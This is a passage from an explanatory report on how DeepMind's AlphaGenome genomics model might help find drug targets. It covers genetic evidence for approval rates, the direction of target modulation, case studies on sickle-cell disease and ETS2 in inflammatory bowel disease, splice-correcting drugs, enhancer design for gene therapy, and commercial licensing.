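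The figure depends on how one counts trials. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, repeated the analysis with their own software and got 2.63 from the same trial data. They got 2.92 with a curated public list of trials and a broader set of genetic evidence, but only 1.52 with a large pool of public trial records. Part of that drop occurs because 36 percent of pairings in the pooled records count as approved, compared with 14 percent in the commercial data, which leaves less room for genetically supported pairings to do better.

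The kind of genetic evidence matters too. On the commercial trial data, Kostiuk and colleagues found a ratio of 4.39 for genes with disease-causing variants in ClinVar, compared with 1.94 for genes from the GWAS Catalog. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* found a similar gap among GWAS genes. The ratio for approval was 2.84 for genes linked to the disease by a probably harmful coding variant, 2.06 for those linked by a map of enhancer contacts, and 1.57 for those linked only by a match with eQTLs or similar molecular data. AlphaGenome's evidence about common diseases resembles the weaker kinds.

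One likely reason for the gap is that researchers often pick the wrong gene at a GWAS location. Minikel and colleagues found that the ratio rose with confidence in the causal gene. Suppose that programmes aimed at the right gene succeed four times as often as unsupported ones, and that programmes aimed at the wrong gene do no better than those without support. If a share *s* of the chosen genes are right, then:

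relative success = 4*s* + (1 − *s*)

The ratio is 1.9 when 30 percent of the genes are right and 2.5 when 50 percent are. A model that improved the choice of gene by that much would be valuable to a drug company even if it was often wrong. Kostiuk and colleagues' software can measure how much a new source of evidence adds to an old one, so somebody could use it to test AlphaGenome's choices, but nobody appears to have published a result yet.

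AlphaGenome's weakness at predicting effect sizes may matter less for finding drug targets than its mistakes about genes. Minikel and colleagues found that variants with small effects on a disease predicted drug success about as well as variants with large ones. For example, common variants of the gene *HMGCR* change cholesterol only slightly, but statins, which block the gene's protein, lower it greatly.

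Even a correctly identified gene seldom becomes a drug target. Of 645 genes that recent studies had newly linked to type 2 diabetes, only two (0.3 percent) were targets of approved diabetes drugs. By comparison, four of 19 genes that cause single-gene forms of diabetes and related conditions were targets of such drugs.

### Block it or boost it

A drug that pushes a target in the wrong direction could make patients worse. Researchers can work out the right direction from whether a variant raises or lowers the gene's activity, which AlphaGenome can predict, and whether it raises or lowers disease risk, which comes from a GWAS.

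| Gene | Version of the DNA | Effect on the gene | Effect on health | Treatment should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ETS2* | Risk version of rs2836882 | More activity | More inflammatory disease | Lower it |
| *SORT1* | T version near the gene | More activity in the liver | Less LDL cholesterol | Raise it |
| *BCL11A* | Certain versions in an intron | Less activity in red-cell precursors | Milder sickle-cell disease | Lower it |

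Blocking a protein is usually easier than activating it, because a small molecule can jam the protein's working part, whereas few molecules make a protein work harder. Chen, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development*, counted 2,553 human genes that existing or experimental drugs act on. Inhibitors exist for 76 percent of these genes and activators for 23 percent. If about half of all risk variants work by lowering a gene's activity, about half of the targets found this way would need an activator.

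The 2.6-fold figure does not account for direction, because most of the databases Minikel and colleagues used do not record it. Chen and colleagues tried to predict direction from genetic data for 47,822 gene-disease pairs. Their predictions had an average auROC of only 0.59, though it was higher for pairs with more genetic evidence. Only 541 of the pairs had an association that passed a strict significance test.

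AlphaGenome could predict some of the missing directions, as it did for part of the GWAS credible sets that DeepMind tested. But its higher auROC for eQTLs is not comparable with 0.59, because predicting whether a gene makes more RNA is easier than predicting which kind of drug will help a patient. Reversing the original cause may also no longer be enough by the time a patient takes a drug, because the variant has acted since conception and the disease has already developed.

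### Sickle-cell disease: a treatment aimed at an enhancer

The best precedent for turning non-coding DNA into a treatment predates AlphaGenome. In sickle-cell disease, a coding variant in the haemoglobin gene *HBB* makes red blood cells stiffen and block small vessels. Before birth, people make foetal haemoglobin, which does not cause this problem. The gene *BCL11A* encodes a transcription factor that shuts down its production after birth.

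In 2007 and 2008, GWAS linked common variants in an intron of *BCL11A* to higher foetal haemoglobin in adults. In 2013, Daniel Bauer, Stuart Orkin and colleagues showed that these variants lie in an enhancer that raises *BCL11A* activity in the precursors of red blood cells. Researchers then used CRISPR to cut the enhancer at many places and found a short stretch where cuts had an especially strong effect. This stretch contains a motif for the transcription factor GATA1.

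Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR therapy, cuts the DNA at that motif. Doctors remove blood stem cells from the patient, a laboratory edits them, and doctors return them after chemotherapy has cleared the old ones. *BCL11A* activity then falls in the red-cell precursors, and foetal haemoglobin rises. British regulators approved the treatment in November 2023 and American ones a month later. Of the 31 patients the US regulator could assess, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

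Targeting the enhancer solved a safety problem. Brain cells and some immune cells also need *BCL11A*, so a drug that blocked the protein throughout the body could be dangerous, but the enhancer matters mainly in cells that are becoming red blood cells. A model that could find similar enhancers for other genes would be very useful, even if the patient's own variant lies elsewhere.

AlphaGenome might not have found the right place to cut. In the calibration preprint, this enhancer was one of the distant elements for which the model's predictions agreed only weakly with the measured effects.

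### Inflammatory bowel disease: 18 months or 30 minutes

Research on *ETS2* shows how much work remains after the gene is known. Stankey and colleagues, in James Lee's group at the Francis Crick Institute, found that the risk version of rs2836882 strengthens a macrophage enhancer and raises *ETS2* activity from about 290,000 letters away. They then had to find out whether this increase causes inflammation.

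Disrupting *ETS2* in human macrophages made them release much less of several inflammatory proteins, including IL-6 and IL-1β. Adding extra *ETS2* RNA to resting macrophages made them resemble those in the gut of people with Crohn's disease, and more RNA had a stronger effect. A treatment should therefore lower *ETS2* activity.

No drug blocks the ETS2 protein directly, so the team looked for one that had the same effect as disrupting the gene. They searched a database of how gene activity changes in cells exposed to about 6,000 small molecules. The largest class of matches was MEK inhibitors, which doctors already use for neurofibromatosis, a condition that causes tumours along nerves. MEK is an enzyme in a chain of signals that activates proteins of the ETS family.

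The team tested one of these drugs, PD-0325901 (also called mirdametinib), on gut samples from ten patients with active, untreated inflammatory bowel disease. It reduced the release of inflammatory proteins about as much as infliximab, a standard antibody treatment. This is promising, but the drug acted only briefly on tissue in a dish, and the experiment could not show whether patients would get better.

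Safety is a serious obstacle because many other tissues need MEK. *The role of ETS2 in macrophage inflammation* (Stankey and Lee, 2025) discusses several alternatives. Drugs that make a cell destroy a chosen protein work poorly on proteins that last less than two hours, and half of a cell's ETS2 is gone in 20 minutes. Drugs that destroy the gene's RNA are hard to deliver to macrophages, which the bone marrow constantly replaces. Stankey and Lee suggest attaching a MEK inhibitor, or a similar drug, to an antibody that macrophages take up. According to Imperial College London's *Major cause of inflammatory bowel disease discovered*, the group is working with the medical charity LifeArc on ways to deliver MEK inhibitors to these cells.

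A treatment should also leave some ETS2 activity in place. About 75 percent of chromosomes in European populations carry the risk version, which is more than 500,000 years old. Stankey and Lee think it survived because stronger inflammation helps people fight bacteria.

According to *Nature*'s news report on AlphaGenome 2, the finding took Lee's group about 18 months, and the new model reproduced it in about 30 minutes. This is a harder test than the *TAL1* mutations were, because the enhancer is almost 40 times as far from its gene and the variant does not lie in a standard PU.1 motif, so a simple motif search could have missed it. Gayoso and colleagues trained the model on DNA and laboratory measurements, so it could not have copied the answer from the published paper.

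The people running the model already knew the answer, though, so they could choose a location with a clear result and check macrophages and *ETS2* first. Someone without that knowledge would have had to choose among predictions for many cell types and genes, with no way to tell a correct prediction from a plausible mistake. The comparison of times also covers only the early steps. AlphaGenome 2 can suggest a variant, a gene, a direction of effect and a cell type, but it cannot predict that ETS2 drives inflammation or that a MEK inhibitor will reduce it.

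Speed would matter most at unexplained locations, and inflammatory bowel disease alone has more than 230 of them. One group would need about 345 years to study them all at 18 months each, while the model would take less than five days at 30 minutes each. *ETS2*'s location went unexplained for about a decade after it was first linked to disease. A convincing test would be to publish predictions for all 230 locations, then have independent laboratories check a random sample in the predicted cells. If even a third were right, the model would save years of work.

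### Drugs that correct splicing

When a variant disturbs splicing, a drug can sometimes act on the RNA instead of a protein. An antisense drug is a synthetic strand, often about 20 letters long, that sticks to a matching stretch of RNA. If it covers a false splice site, the cell may go back to using the normal one. Nusinersen, approved in 2016 for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, instead covers a signal that makes cells skip an exon of the gene *SMN2*. The cells then include the exon and make more of a protein the patient lacks.

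This route suits AlphaGenome because the model predicts splicing well and its predictions identify the place to cover. A developer might consider it for cases like the *DNM1* variant described earlier, which creates a false splice site. But that site is only 39 letters from the normal one, so a strand that covered it might also cover signals needed for splicing at the normal site, and block both.

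AlphaGenome cannot represent a drug bound to RNA. A researcher could edit the model's input to scramble the letters the drug would cover and see whether the predicted splicing improves, but changing letters is not the same as covering them. Such drugs also cannot repair every splicing fault. If a variant has destroyed a normal splice site, there may be nothing useful to cover. The drug must reach the right cells too, which for nusinersen requires injections into the fluid around the spinal cord.

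### Designing switches for gene therapy

Latysheva also proposed designing new DNA that turns on a therapeutic gene in nerve cells but not in muscle cells. Gene therapies often use a modified virus to carry a working gene into the body, and the virus may enter tissues where the gene could do harm. A selective enhancer would keep the gene off in those tissues. It has to be short because the most widely used virus holds only about 4,700 letters of DNA.

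To design one, a researcher can start with a random sequence, try changes to its letters, and keep those that improve a score such as:

score = predicted activity in nerve cells − highest predicted activity in any other tissue

After many rounds, the sequence should have a high score. But the search also favours sequences that the model scores too highly by mistake. Suppose that 10,000 candidates have no real preference for nerve cells, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best candidate would probably score nearly 4 purely because of error. Every promising design therefore needs a laboratory test, preferably in an animal, because the risk is activity in other tissues, which a dish of nerve cells does not contain.

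The approach has worked with smaller models. In 2024, Sager Gosai and colleagues used one called Malinois to design short sequences for blood, liver and nerve cell lines, and many were more selective than natural ones. The evidence for AlphaGenome is weaker because it had trouble with selective enhancers in *BEND 2.0*. AlphaGenome 2 distinguishes cell types better and may also improve on this task.

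The Atlas may help designers choose the parts. It includes more than 2,500 recurring motifs and their positions across the genome. Kahn reports that Julia Zeitlinger of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research used these maps to sort transcription factors by what they do in different cells. Some repressors, for example, leave the DNA open but still keep the gene off. A designer who looked only at chromatin accessibility could mistake a sequence they bind for an active switch. Zeitlinger said four decades of experiments had validated only a tiny share of the predicted motifs.

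### No target yet

No confirmed drug target or therapy credited to AlphaGenome appears to have emerged by early December 2026. In its Atlas announcement, Google DeepMind looks forward to "finding novel therapeutic targets" but does not name one. The model had been available for less than 18 months, far too short a time to develop a drug, so the lack of a therapy is weak evidence about its value. The lack of a new target with supporting experiments is slightly more informative, because one could have appeared in that time.

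The closest results come from Gareth Hawkes's search for rare variants that affect protein levels. In one region, the Atlas helped reduce 526 candidate variants to four, according to Kahn. But the two proteins that DeepMind highlighted were already drug targets. Roxadustat, an anaemia drug, blocks EGLN1 and related enzymes. People with more of the protein made by *PLA2G7* tend to have more heart disease, but darapladib, which blocks that protein, failed to prevent heart attacks in two large trials reported in 2014. Finding a variant that changes the amount of a protein is useful, but it does not show that changing the protein will treat a disease.

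### What drug companies have to pay for

Academic researchers have free access, but drug companies need a commercial licence. In January 2026, a commercial version of the model was still in early testing. By September, Google DeepMind was offering the original model to companies through Model Garden, a catalogue of AI models on Google Cloud, and had promised commercial access to the Atlas "soon". Scientific American contrasted this with DeepMind's AlphaFold database of protein structures, which drug companies could use for free.

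Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, develops drugs with AI and could compete with some of these customers. According to Kahn, Pushmeet Kohli told reporters that Isomorphic would also need a commercial licence for the Atlas, but did not specify the terms. For a large company, the fee is likely to be small compared with the cost of a clinical trial. It could matter more to a small company that wants to screen thousands of variants before choosing a target.
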